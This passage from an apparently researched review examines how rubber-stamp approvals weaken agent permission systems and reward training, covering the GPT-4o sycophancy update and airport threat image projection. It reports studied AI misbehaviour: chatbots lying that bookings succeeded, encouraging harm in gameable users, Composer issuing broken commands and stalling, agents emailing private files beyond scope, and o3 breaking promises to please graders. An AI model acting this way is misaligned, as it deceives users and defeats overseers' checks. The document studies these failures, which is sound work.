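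The calculation fails if the same person keeps making the same mistake. Suppose 13.6% of developers always recognise a certain kind of bad request and the rest never do, while 3% always refuse the equivalent good request and the rest always approve it. The first approval still has a ratio of 0.89. Later approvals add no information, because a developer who approved once was always going to approve again, so the ratio is still 0.89 after 20 approvals or 200.

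Real developers fall somewhere between these two cases, but there is good reason to expect one person's verdicts on different agents to rise and fall together. In the GitHub study by Yu and colleagues, 108 people had reviewed code from more than one agent. Among those with enough reviews of a given agent to compare, approval rose by 9.4 percentage points for Codex, 9.8 for Copilot and 8.7 for Devin. The similar increases suggest that the reviewers had changed more than the agents had. A trust score for each agent would still have risen, and the three scores would have seemed to confirm each other. The evidence is limited, because very few reviewers had reviewed two agents often enough to compare them directly, and all the agents could have improved at once.

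An agent's record also depends heavily on who reviews it. Of the 400 people in that study, 52 never approved anything and five approved everything. An agent reviewed only by people among the 52 would have an approval rate of zero, even though some of them may have left comments and let a colleague decide. Approvals from several people are better evidence than the same number from one, provided that the reviewers don't all depend on the same uninformative prompt, but a system that stores only the total can't distinguish between these cases.

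The number of updates can also overstate the amount of evidence. Shukla and colleagues replayed each set of 20 synthetic decisions three times to stabilise the weights, and described the result as 60 effective decisions. Replaying data is a normal way to train a small model, but the 40 repeats add no new information about the developer.

### Rewarding an agent for its reviewer's fatigue

In *The Digital Apprentice*, Weber and Taneja (2026) propose an agent that earns autonomy separately for each skill. It first only observes, then drafts work for a person to check, and eventually works alone. They warn that a low correction rate can mean either that the agent is competent or that the reviewer has stopped checking.

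An agent is promoted only if its correction rate is below a fixed limit and lower than it was three review periods earlier. If the system has a reliable automatic measure of quality, enough of the agent's work must pass that too. A person must also authorise the promotion. Demotion happens automatically if corrections become too frequent or the work becomes too unfamiliar.

An agent can meet the requirement for improvement simply because its reviewer is getting tired. Suppose 10% of an agent's requests are bad throughout, and the reviewer's catch rate falls from 17% to 5%, as it did over a session in Anthropic's experiment. If the reviewer also wrongly refuses 3% of good requests throughout, the share of all requests refused falls from 4.4% to 3.2%. The agent appears to have improved even though it hasn't changed. An agent that never needed a correction could not meet the requirement, because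 its correction rate can't fall below zero. The automatic demotion is also less protective than it seems, since a reviewer who has stopped making corrections won't trigger the limit on them.

Weber and Taneja recommend monitoring the reviewer as well as the agent, by occasionally mixing cases with known answers in among the real ones. Requiring a person to authorise each promotion helps if that person looks at more than the correction rate. If the same tired reviewer authorises the promotion, that approval may be another rubber stamp. Weber and Taneja's small trial measured the quality of the agent's output and did not test the promotion rule.

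### Predicting what the user would allow

An agent can also try to predict the user's answer to a request it has never made before. For *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) recruited 205 people to train an imaginary personal assistant. Participants read about tasks such as booking a flight and decided whether the assistant could share particular pieces of their data with the tools involved. They could choose "always share" or "never share", or answer yes or no for that occasion only.

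The researchers then built a system to predict these decisions. It gave a language model the person's earlier answers, some facts about the person, and predictions based on people who had answered similarly. The system was right 85.1% of the time overall, and 94.4% of the time on the quarter of requests where its confidence was highest.

A program that always predicted "share" would achieve most of that accuracy. It would be right 69% of the time, because participants had chosen to share in 5,244 of the 7,563 decisions in the data. Without the person's earlier answers, the system was right 66.9% of the time, so the history improved its accuracy meaningfully. But even with the history, the system would have shared data in about 15% of the cases in which the person had chosen "never share".

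The system was scored against participants' own choices, so the 85.1% measures how well it imitates people. For many privacy decisions, that is the right thing to measure. Only the user can say whether they are happy to share their music history, and a system that matches their answer has served them well. Wu, Yang and colleagues were also careful to count only "always share" and "never share" answers, which participants had chosen knowing that the assistant would apply them in future. An answer to an ordinary approval prompt doesn't show that the user wants it applied again.

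But that care made the test easier. On average, participants chose one of the two permanent answers less than half the time, and the test left out the requests for which they wanted the assistant to ask again, which were probably the hardest for them to decide.

Imitating a user's decisions is a poorer goal when the user has misjudged what a task requires. The researchers determined in advance which data each task needed, and they found that almost everyone shared some unnecessary data. When participants wrongly believed that a piece of data was needed, they shared it about 78% of the time. A system that predicted those answers perfectly would repeat the mistakes. The prediction test also appears to have included only requests for data that the tasks needed. If so, it doesn't show how the system would respond to an agent that asks for too much.

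The people who are easiest to predict may not make the best decisions. Prediction accuracy was 98% for one participant, whose willingness to share barely varied across areas of life, and 49% for another, who shared freely about travel and health but usually refused for finance and shopping. Both may have had good reasons for their choices. But a user who approves everything without reading would be perfectly predictable, as would the physician who overrides every alert.

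### When one approval covers later actions

Saved rules, such as the one for `npm test`, involve no prediction. They are common and often very broad. Anthropic reports that in June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had manually created a rule allowing some shell commands, a share that was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. It also reports that 62% of users had either bypassed permission prompts or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command, that 5% allow any shell command, and that another 43% allow any command that starts with the name of an interpreter such as Python. If the last two figures are shares of all active users, nearly everyone who has written a rule has given the agent close to unlimited access.

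A rule for an interpreter has the same weakness as the one for `npm test`, because it applies no matter what the script does. Zhong and colleagues point out that even a single approval of `python3 setup.py` permits whatever code the file contains. A rule that covers all Python commands permits more, because the agent can write a new script and run it without asking.

Rules can also stay in force after the need that prompted them has passed. *Options, Not Clicks* (Li, Khabra and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asks an agent to answer a product inquiry. The agent searches the sales folder for prices, and the user, tired of prompts, chooses "Always Allow" for the search tool. Later in the task, the agent uses the same tool to search the user's home directory and emails a private file it finds there. The permission system doesn't intervene because the user has already approved the tool.

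Li and colleagues propose an alternative, ConLeash, which attaches limits to each saved approval. The user might allow searches in the sales folder only, or emails with certain attachments to certain recipients, and the system prompts the user again if the agent exceeds those limits. In 50 recorded sessions with real agents, ConLeash detected 278 of the 291 cases where the agent exceeded them. This addresses rules that cover more than the user meant, but it does less about habit, because each detected case produces another prompt. Someone who always approves will widen the limits one step at a time, and ConLeash will save each step as a new rule. To guard against this, users can also set prohibitions that later approvals can't override, such as never sending files from outside the project.

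People seem more reluctant to make a permanent decision when they aren't in the middle of a task. Before the simulated day began, Yan asked some participants to set rules for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data. They could choose "allow", "ask" or "never", and chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules. These participants blocked about 20 percentage points less overreach than those who set no rules and reviewed every action individually. Only 15 of the 148 overreaching actions that went ahead did so because of an "allow" rule. Participants approved the other 133 at the time. Yan compared the designs as wholes, so it is unclear why people with rules approved more. They may have assumed that the rules had already dealt with anything serious.

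Software can also treat an earlier approval as a precedent when the user hasn't saved a rule. Anthropic tested an early version of its auto mode classifier on 52 real actions that had exceeded what the user authorised, and the classifier let through about nine (17%). In most of the misses Anthropic examined, it had identified the danger but wrongly classed the action as authorised. Sometimes the user had approved a similar action earlier, and Anthropic comments that "one approval isn't a pattern". A run of reflexive approvals would be no better evidence of consent, even if it counted as a pattern. Anthropic tried to fix the problem by changing the classifier's instructions but found no change whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

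Part of the design protects against false precedents. The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's actions but not the agent's explanations, so the agent can't influence its decision by claiming that the user "implicitly approved it earlier". Until the user switches to another mode, auto mode also suspends saved rules that let the agent run arbitrary code. Narrower rules, such as permission to run a code formatter, stay in force.

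The user's original request can mislead an automated checker in a similar way. *Explicit authorization scope improves LLM-based permission checking in coding agents* (2026) tested the checkers in three widely used coding agents and found that they wrongly approved between 54% and 93% of actions outside the scope of the request. In one example, a checker let an agent delete another user's files. The checkers did better when they had an explicit statement of what the user had authorised.

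### What the system stops learning

An agent that acts without asking gets no new approvals or rejections for those actions, just as a hospital gets no responses to alerts it has hidden. Hedwig updates its weights after each decision by the developer, but it normally runs actions that score above 0.20 without asking. A few approvals can therefore raise the score for a kind of edit above that level, and the score may then stay there because the developer is no longer asked about those edits.

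This makes too much trust much harder to correct than too much caution. If Hedwig is too cautious about an edit, it asks, the developer approves, and the score rises. If it is too trusting, it doesn't ask, so the developer has no prompt to refuse and the score doesn't fall. Even if verdicts were wrong equally often in both directions, the errors left uncorrected would mostly be cases of too much trust.

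Conditions may also have changed since the old approvals. The language model's supplier may replace it with a new version, or a utility file may become part of the login system. Some of Hedwig's features, such as security sensitivity, could reflect the second change, but the count of five approvals and no denials would stay the same in both cases.

Hedwig has other ways to detect problems. It runs the project's tests on changes, and a history of failures can affect later scores. The developer can also inspect a summary of actions in the middle band, then correct the agent or revoke its permission. These are advantages over a saved rule, which just stays in effect. But tests find only the faults that someone thought to test for, and a person who approves prompts without reading them is unlikely to study a list of actions that have already happened.

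The system could also ask about a random sample of the actions it would otherwise run silently. This would restore the flow of verdicts, but it is inefficient if the reviewer is inattentive. If 1% of silent actions are bad and the system asks about 2% of them, a reviewer with a catch rate of 13.6% would refuse one bad action for about every 37,000 that the agent takes. For each bad action refused, the reviewer would also refuse about 22 good ones, so the refusals would be hard to interpret. Random sampling works much better if the sampled actions go to someone who has time to examine them properly.

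### How much attention does it save?

The designers argue that fewer prompts leave users more attention for the important ones. This is plausible, and the trial in which intensive care units removed irrelevant alerts supports it. Whether an adaptive agent makes users safer depends on how much more carefully they read the remaining prompts and how many bad actions the agent now takes without asking.

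For a rough comparison using Anthropic's figures, suppose a developer who sees every request catches 13.6% of the bad ones. With an adaptive agent that asks less often, suppose the developer stays as alert as the testers were early in a session and catches 17%. If a share $s$ of the bad actions run without a request, the developer catches $0.17\,(1-s)$ of the total. This exceeds 13.6% only if $s$ is below 20%, so the agent must still ask about more than four-fifths of its bad actions.

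The argument is much stronger if people read prompts properly when the prompts are rarer and more relevant. With a catch rate of 60%, about what Yan's participants achieved when they approved each action individually, the agent could run up to 77% of its bad actions without asking and the developer would still catch more than before. Nobody has measured which of these cases is closer to the truth for an agent like Hedwig. Adaptive autonomy could also be worthwhile because it saves time, even if the developer caught slightly fewer bad actions, as long as hard constraints covered the most harmful ones.

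In either case, the result depends on how well the system distinguishes dangerous actions from safe ones, and a score trained on rubber-stamp approvals does this poorly. *Soei* (2026) proposes basing autonomy on whether an agent's work holds up when checked, so a developer who clicked "yes" all day would have no effect on the agent's autonomy. The agent could edit files without step-by-step approval once its claims about its work had been verified or flagged as unverified, and it would lose that freedom automatically if its results worsened, for example after a model upgrade. The proposal still needs testing, and it would work best for tasks whose results a computer can check. A test can more easily establish that a function returns the right answer than that the user wanted the agent to email a file.

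## Reward models trained on user approval

Hedwig's score changes how often one developer sees a prompt. When a company uses approvals as a reward in training, the approvals change the model for every user, including those who read carefully before approving.

### From a click to a reward

*Reinforcement learning* scores each of a model's outputs with a number called a reward, and training makes high-scoring outputs more likely. Cursor uses approvals directly as rewards for Tab, a model that suggests a programmer's next edit, which the programmer accepts by pressing the Tab key. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, by Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, gives a simplified version of the reward. An accepted suggestion gets 0.75, a rejected one gets −0.25, and showing nothing gets 0. If programmers accept a suggestion with probability $p$, the average reward for showing it is $0.75p - 0.25(1-p) =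 p - 0.25$. The model therefore maximizes its average reward by showing only suggestions with more than a 25% chance of acceptance.

Whether the code is correct affects the reward only if it changes what programmers accept. A wrong suggestion that they accept 40% of the time gets an average reward of 0.15. A correct but unusual one that they accept 20% of the time gets -0.05, so the model learns to withhold it. The new Tab model made 21% fewer suggestions than the old one, with a 28% higher acceptance rate. Accepted suggestions therefore rose by only about 1%, and the main benefit was fewer unwanted interruptions. Acceptance is a good measure of that benefit, but it doesn't show whether the accepted code worked.

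Other companies first train a reward model on users' clicks, then use it to train the chatbot. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen et al., 2025) describes a reward model that Meta trained on "Love" reactions, heart emojis that users can attach to a chatbot's replies. Only about 0.1% of replies received a heart, so the researchers raised the share to 10% in a training set of a million examples. They labelled all replies without a heart 0, whether the user disliked them or just didn't react. The reward model estimated how likely a reply was to get a heart, and the researchers used it alongside separate reward models for helpfulness and safety.

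In a live test, the version with the most weight on hearts received 28% more hearts than the baseline. Its tone became noticeably more cheerful, but its helpfulness and safety scores fell. With too much weight on hearts, models also learned to close with lines such as "Bye! Sending Love!", because users often left a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation. This is *reward hacking*, in which a model earns a high reward without doing what its designers wanted.

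### Which mistakes average out

A reward model trained on approvals learns to predict approval. If some reviewers inspect an answer and the rest judge it by appearance, the chance of approval is

$$P(\text{approve}) = a\,c + (1-a)\,s,$$

where $a$ is the share of verdicts that are attentive, $c$ is the chance that a reviewer approves the answer after inspecting it, and $s$ is the chance that a reviewer approves it from its appearance. (In this formula, $c$ is not the catch rate.)

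Suppose a correct answer is plainly written, with $c = 0.9$ and $s = 0.5$, and a wrong one is fluent and confident, with $c = 0.2$ and $s = 0.95$. The correct answer's chance of approval is $0.5 + 0.4a$ and the wrong one's is $0.95 - 0.75a$. The two are equal at $a = 0.45/1.15$, or about 39%. Below that, the wrong answer earns more reward. The table adds a third answer that is both correct and fluent, with $c = 0.9$ and $s = 0.95$.

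| Attentive share of verdicts | Correct, plain | Wrong, fluent | Correct, fluent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 90% | 20% | 90% |
| 50% | 70% | 57.5% | 92.5% |
| 39% | 66% | 66% | 93% |
| 25% | 60% | 76% | 94% |
| 0% | 50% | 95% | 95% |

The problem should not be overstated. As the last column shows, a model that can write a correct, fluent answer gets the highest reward for doing so as long as anyone is checking. But when few people check, fluency raises the reward much more than correctness does. The danger is therefore greatest on hard tasks, where the model can more easily write a convincing answer than a correct one.

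More data doesn't fix the ranking. At an attentive share of 25%, a reward model trained on ten verdicts per answer might rank the plain correct answer above the wrong one by luck, but with ten thousand per answer it will almost certainly rank the wrong one higher.

Reviewers who approve everything without looking do less damage to a reward model that compares answers than reviewers who glance, who teach it to prefer answers that look right at a glance. If inattentive reviewers approve 97% of answers regardless of appearance, the correct answer leads the wrong one by $0.7a$, where $a$ is the attentive share, and this lead is positive however small $a$ is. At an attentive share of 10%, the reward model needs about 50 times as many verdicts to detect the difference as it would if everyone were attentive, but it does reach the right ranking. By contrast, blind approvals directly raise a trust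 score.

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, work out the mathematics for a common training method in which a model writes several answers to one prompt and learns from how each compares with the group average. The outcome depends on

$$J = P(\text{reward} \mid \text{good}) - P(\text{reward} \mid \text{bad}),$$

which for a human reviewer equals the catch rate minus the false-refusal rate. If $J$ is positive, bad answers die out, and errors in the reward only slow this down. If $J$ is zero, nothing systematic happens, and if it is negative, bad answers take over. The researchers saw the same reversal when they trained a small model to write Python with deliberately corrupted rewards.

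With the 13.6% catch rate of Anthropic's testers and a false-refusal rate of 3%, $J$ is about 0.11. By the equation of Rad and colleagues, when half the answers are bad, such a reviewer's verdicts would still drive learning about a fifth as fast as perfect ones. But this calculation treats all bad answers as equally likely to win approval. In the example above, $J$ is $1.15a - 0.45$, which is negative when $a$ is below the same 39%.

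Even a good $J$ at the start of training can be misleading. Suppose the attentive share is 25%, and nine in ten wrong answers are clumsy while the rest are fluent. If reviewers approve 25% of the clumsy wrong answers and 76% of the fluent ones, they approve 30% of wrong answers overall. They approve 60% of plain correct answers, so $J$ is 0.3. Training removes the clumsy answers, but it makes the fluent wrong ones more common because reviewers approve them more often than plain correct ones. Eventually, most of the remaining errors are ones that reviewers miss.

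Experiments on models trained to solve maths problems give conflicting results on how harmful ordinary label errors are. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) reports that test results in most settings stayed close to those with clean labels when up to 30% of labels were wrong. *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) found measurable losses at 20 to 30% and no safe threshold. Both results are consistent with the idea that such errors mainly make training less effective.

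*Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?* (2026) distinguishes two kinds of wrong label. A label that the model never reproduces only wastes data, but one that matches an answer the model can already give reinforces that answer. Mistaken approvals are always the second, harmful kind, because users approve what the model has just produced.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-known deployed case is an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT. OpenAI finished releasing it on 25 April 2025. The updated model was *sycophantic*, meaning it tried too hard to please. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger, encouraged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions.

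The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI considers this signal often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But its early assessment was that the update's changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. It also thought user feedback had probably amplified the shift toward sycophancy, because users sometimes prefer agreeable answers.

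OpenAI's tests before the launch generally looked good, but none of the tests required for deployment measured sycophancy. Users in a small trial seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers said that its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI decided that the positive results outweighed their impressions, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

The user trial was a weak check because it relied on much the same evidence as the new reward. OpenAI judges such trials by thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, which answers users prefer, and how much they use the model. A model trained to earn thumbs-ups should do well in a trial that counts them, whether or not its advice is good. The expert testers' impressions were vague but more independent of the reward.

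By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see that the model wasn't behaving as intended. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours. It promised to add tests for sycophancy, to let behaviour problems block a launch even when the numbers look good, and to give more weight to hands-on testing. OpenAI had already admitted in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that it had focused too much on short-term feedback, and said it would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. That should help when users come to regret bad advice, but not when they never find out it was bad.

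This case doesn't show how much of the change came from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, because the update also changed the model's memory and added fresher data, and OpenAI has not published a comparison that separates these effects. The case also isn't evidence about fatigue, since people who click a thumbs-up have usually chosen to react, and they may have read the answer closely and liked being told they were right.

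### Evaluators who tried hard and were still misled

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tests whether training on approval makes wrong answers more convincing. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the standard way to train a language model with a reward model.

The study used two tasks. In the first, a model answered a question about a long passage and argued for its answer, and 35 freelancers had three minutes to judge each answer. In the second, the model wrote a program, and ten students experienced in Python had ten minutes to judge it and could run their own tests. Evaluators judged outputs from before and after RLHF without knowing which was which, and earned more for correct verdicts.

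| Task and source of the reward | Change in approval, percentage points | Wrong answers approved before RLHF | Wrong answers approved after RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward model trained for this task | +6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, reward model trained on general chat preferences | +9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, passing the two simplest tests | +14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Approval rose in all three settings, but correctness hardly changed. The share of wrong programs that evaluators caught fell from about 70% to 52%. Incorrect programs written after RLHF were harder to read and often passed every test the evaluators wrote, while those written before RLHF typically failed the first test. On the reading task, the model became better at inventing or selecting evidence that sounded convincing.

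Fatigue doesn't explain these results. Evaluators used the full three minutes on the reading task before and after RLHF. They spent slightly longer on the post-RLHF programs, 558 seconds compared with 540, and wrote slightly more tests.

The results for the reading task have since come into serious doubt. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'* (ICLR Blogposts), Aaryan Chandna, Lukas Fluri and Micah Carroll examined the code and found that it had cut the passages so short that 86 to 88% of the questions were impossible to answer. The reward model never saw the passage, so it could not reward correct answers and could only reward arguments that sounded good.

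A rerun of the setting with general chat preferences used a newer model and gave both models full passages. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and the reward hacking disappeared. The newer model also didn't reward hack when the passages were cut as in the original experiment, but it learned very little. The rerun didn't include the human evaluation or the other settings.

Wen's team replied in another version of the critique, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*. The team argues that many companies cut long texts in training, and says it withheld the passage from the reward model to imitate people who don't have time to check a long document.

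That reply doesn't successfully defend the claim that ordinary RLHF misleads people by default, but it makes the experiment more relevant to rubber-stamping. A reward model that can't see the passage is like a reviewer with an attentive share of zero. Rewarding answers on appearance alone left accuracy flat and made wrong answers more persuasive. In the rerun, honest work was rewarded because the reward model had the evidence. Both results fit the formula well, although the newer model caused part of the difference between them.

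The programming result is more reliable. The code also cut about a third of the programming prompts and limited program length, which may have encouraged dense code. Chandna and his co-authors would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the effect. Nine of the ten evaluators made more errors after RLHF, although with so few people the result only just reaches conventional statistical significance.

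### Targeting the people who approve too easily

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained chatbots on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one scenario, a user asks for help with a booking, and the booking tool returns an error the user can't see. Users tend to give a thumbs-down when the chatbot reports the error, so the model learned to lie that the booking had succeeded or to talk the user out of the trip.

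In a therapy scenario, the researchers made only some users "gameable", meaning they gave positive feedback when the chatbot encouraged harmful behaviour. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the model learned to recognise them from their described character and encourage their harmful behaviour, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language showed no difference between the model before and after training.

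Under the attentive-share formula, a small minority of inattentive users can be enough for a model to be rewarded for wrong answers. Suppose 98% of users inspect 90% of answers and 2% inspect only 10%. The overall attentive share is 88%, far above the 39% threshold. But inattentive users approve the fluent wrong answer 87.5% of the time and the plain correct one only 54%. A model that can tell the groups apart earns the most reward by giving the wrong answer to the inattentive users and the correct one to everyone else.

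Williams and colleagues didn't test real users, and they chose scenarios where they expected trouble. Their results show that a standard training method can produce this strategy when feedback rewards it, but not how often real feedback does. A model could in principle also learn to recognise a tired reviewer, for example from short replies late in a long session, but they didn't test that.

Jackson and colleagues describe milder tricks in a live product, Cursor's coding agent Composer. Composer learned to issue a deliberately broken command when it was likely to fail a task, because training discarded examples with broken commands and so never penalised them. It also learned to put off risky edits by asking questions, since it couldn't lose reward for code it hadn't written. Cursor fixed the first problem by counting broken commands as failures, and the second by changing the reward.

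The Cursor team argues that real users make reward hacks easier to catch, because people who need working code are less forgiving than a benchmark. This is plausible for the tricks they found. The questions showed up in monitoring because they sharply reduced the share of replies that edited code. A wrong edit that looks right might improve the monitored metrics instead. In a live comparison, 2.28% more of Composer's edits stayed in users' code after this training. An edit that stays is better evidence than a click, because the user has had time to find any faults, but edits that nobody examines also stay.

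### From tired reviewers to agreeable agents

Mitchell and colleagues argue that these effects could form a feedback loop. Training on tired people's approvals could make the model's output easier to approve and harder to think about. Reviewers would then check even less, and the next round of training would use worse verdicts. This can happen without anyone intending it, whenever approval differs from the careful judgement it stands for. They support the possibility by argument and do not test it with an experiment.

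Anthropic's testers caught fewer dangerous commands as a session went on, which is evidence for the start of the loop, although the late-session figure was rough. Companies train on user feedback, including thumbs ratings, hearts and accepted edits. No company is known to train on permission clicks, so that part of the loop is inferred from similar signals.

Strong evidence shows that training makes models better at winning approval, and the clearest comes from Meta's live test. The evidence that training makes mistakes harder to spot is weaker and comes mainly from the programming experiment by Wen and colleagues.

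The least certain step in the feedback loop is the last one, in which more agreeable output makes reviewers less attentive. The programming evaluators spent slightly more time on the misleading programs, the opposite of what we would expect if the loop held. But the study was short and evaluators earned more for correct verdicts, so people might behave differently at work.

No published study has shown that fatigue itself changes what a model learns. Wen's evaluators weren't tired, Williams's users were simulated, and OpenAI didn't report how attentive its users were. Mitchell and colleagues propose measuring whether an agent's style changes as its reviewer tires, but haven't done so. To test the effect directly, researchers could train one copy of a model on verdicts from early in reviewers' sessions and another on verdicts from late in the same reviewers' sessions, then have experts check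 both copies' work.

Even if such a test found an effect, fatigue might not be the main cause. Suppose careful reviewers approve 20% of dangerous commands and careless ones approve 95%, the same rates as for the fluent wrong answer. Anthropic's testers approved 83% early in a session and 95% late, so the share of careful reviewers would be 16% early and zero late. Both are well below 39%, the share at which the wrong answer and the plain correct one would tie. Fatigue would widen the wrong answer's lead from 27 percentage points to 45, but the wrong answer would be ahead from the start.

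### Cleaner data, expert raters and AI feedback

Instead of training on raw approvals, developers can filter the data, pay experts to judge outputs, or use another AI model as the judge. Each of these helps with part of the problem.

Filtering works best on errors that are obvious to someone other than the user. Meta's reward model gave low scores to justified refusals because users rarely respond to a refusal with a heart. Han and colleagues tried to remove such examples with a safety classifier, but this helped only marginally. They relied on the separate safety reward instead, and safety scores still fell somewhat.

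Williams and colleagues had a second language model remove harmful conversations from the training data. This often reduced the harm, but in the booking scenario the model stopped falsely claiming that bookings had succeeded and instead learned to steer users away from booking, which the filter was worse at recognising. Mixing in safety training data did little to stop the harmful behaviour in the therapy scenario, even when it made up three-quarters of the data. It did improve the model's scores on standard tests, so developers who looked only at those scores would have thought the problem was shrinking.

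Empty approvals, which reviewers give without checking the output, are especially hard to filter. A filter can remove an approval of something visibly harmful. If the fault is hidden, the filter has to detect it or use information about the reviewer, which statistical methods for weighting raters try to supply.

Paying experts addresses the problem more directly because it raises the share of attentive verdicts. In the example, the correct answer wins once four in ten verdicts are attentive. Paid raters are also harder to exploit individually, because the model usually has no information about who will judge it. But experts also need enough time. Wen's programming evaluators were wrong about 31% of programs even before RLHF. Careful verdicts can also be wasted if the reward model lacks the information they were based on. Wen's task-specific reward model learned from evaluators who had no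 time limit, but it wasn't given the passage, so it could still only learn what a convincing argument sounds like. Han and colleagues object that experts following a company's guidelines may not want what ordinary users want. This matters for tone and style, but much less for whether a command deletes the wrong files.

AI judges don't get tired, but they tend to repeat the same mistakes, and more data doesn't average out consistent mistakes. Graders that aren't language models can have the same problem. In Wen's programming task, the reward was an automatic check of two simple tests, and the model learned to write programs that passed simple tests.

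Models can also learn to follow the grader more generally. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, studied versions of OpenAI's o3 model saved at different points in one training run that included no safety training. They trained two copies of each version on invented documents. In one copy's documents, the grader rewarded finishing the task while company leaders preferred honesty, and in the other's, these preferences were reversed. They then gave both copies a coding task they could finish only by breaking an explicit promise.

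| Stage of o3's training | Promise broken, grader said to reward finishing | Promise broken, grader said to reward honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version's behaviour depended heavily on what it believed the grader wanted, even when its developers were said to want the opposite. This shows that taking people out of the grading doesn't remove the incentive to please the grader. A model that aims for the right result and one that aims for the grader's approval behave identically whenever the grader is right, so good scores from that grader don't distinguish them. Højmark and colleagues didn't compare AI graders with tired people, so their results don't show that AI graders are worse, and the versions they tested lacked the safety training that a released model would have.

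AI feedback therefore works well against fatigue but only partly addresses errors caused by judging on appearance. Mitchell and colleagues accept training on preferences only if developers check the approvals against an independent measure of oversight quality, and the same condition makes sense for an AI judge. OpenAI's expert testers came closest to providing such a check before the GPT-4o launch, but the company had no rule requiring it to listen to them.

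## Airport screening and planted test items

An airport screener checks a long run of harmless bags for the occasional dangerous one, much as a developer checks an agent's commands. Many airports measure how often screeners succeed by using software that occasionally adds the image of a weapon to the scan of a real bag and records whether the screener notices. The fake weapon is a *planted test*, a known bad item placed among real ones. The share of planted tests that a person catches estimates their catch rate, which no approval log contains.

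### Rare threats are easier to miss

In 2005, the psychologists Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner had people search artificial baggage images and varied the share that contained a target. The miss rate was four times as high when 1% of images contained a target as when 50% did, according to the summary in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (Chen and Howe, 2016). Later experiments found the same *rare-target effect* with other kinds of images. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that untrained people can miss 40% or more of targets that appear in 10% of images or fewer.

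People miss a larger share of targets as those targets become rarer. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes data from a game whose players look for 78 kinds of illegal item. Players spotted 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. The rarest items may also have been the hardest to recognise, which could explain some of the gap.

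Even trained airport screeners are worse at finding threats when threats are rare. Hopkin's *Baggage Screeners Detect Danger Better with More Danger to Detect* describes a 2013 study by Wolfe and colleagues in which newly trained screeners searched five sets of bags. Threats were rare in every set but the fourth, where the screeners were better at finding them. The improvement carried over to the fifth set, where threats were rare again.

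One reason for the effect is that people become less willing to report something they seldom see, which lowers both the catch rate and the false-refusal rate. In some experiments, they also became worse at telling targets from harmless objects. *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (Dewis, Hout and colleagues, 2026) attributes most misses to drifting attention. All three could affect a developer who almost never sees a dangerous command, although finding a knife in a cluttered image is a different task from understanding a line of text.

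Several obvious remedies have failed in the laboratory, including two that a designer might try on an approval prompt. Making people wait before they can answer doesn't eliminate the effect. Letting them correct an answer works in easy searches, where people sometimes press the button too soon, but not in hard ones. Adding a second searcher has had mixed results, partly because two people tend to miss the same targets.

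Wolfe's group had more success with bursts of common targets. The researchers showed people 1,000 images, 2% of which had targets, and inserted ten blocks of 40 images in which half had targets. They told people after each image in these blocks whether they were right. People then missed rare targets no more often than common ones, but they also raised more false alarms.

### How Threat Image Projection works

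Airports call their version of planted testing *Threat Image Projection*, or TIP. Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025), in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, describe how it worked for cabin baggage at one European airport:

1. The software selects a small share of bags, 2.9% at this airport, and picks a prerecorded X-ray image of a bomb, gun, knife or other prohibited item from a library of about 1,000.
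2. It projects the item at a random position into the X-ray image of the passenger's bag.
3. The screener presses a button if they suspect a threat.
4. A message immediately tells the screener whether the item was fictional. If it was, the screener examines the bag again without it. If it wasn't, staff search the bag by hand or test it for traces of explosives.
5. The system records whether the screener detected the fictional item.

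A screener who doesn't respond in time also gets a message saying they missed a test (Hofer and Schwaninger, 2005, *Using threat image projection data for assessing individual screener performance*). The European Union requires extra training for screeners whose scores fall below a threshold, and some airports reward or penalise screeners according to their scores.

TIP for cabin baggage doesn't give a reliable false-refusal rate, because a screener who stops a bag with no fictional item in it may have found a real knife or an oversized bottle of water. Screeners of checked baggage usually can't see the passengers or their luggage, so the software can show them complete images of invented bags, half of them harmless. Stopping one of the harmless bags is clearly a false alarm.

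### What a TIP score measures

In an early test of whether individual scores are reliable, Hofer and Schwaninger compared 333 cabin screeners' scores on odd and even days. A good measure of skill should rank people similarly on both, but the correlation was only 0.19 for one month of data and 0.33 for seven. Most of these screeners detected nearly all the fictional items, so their scores could differ only slightly. For 74 screeners of checked baggage, who had harder images, the correlation was 0.70 after one month and 0.94 after sixteen.

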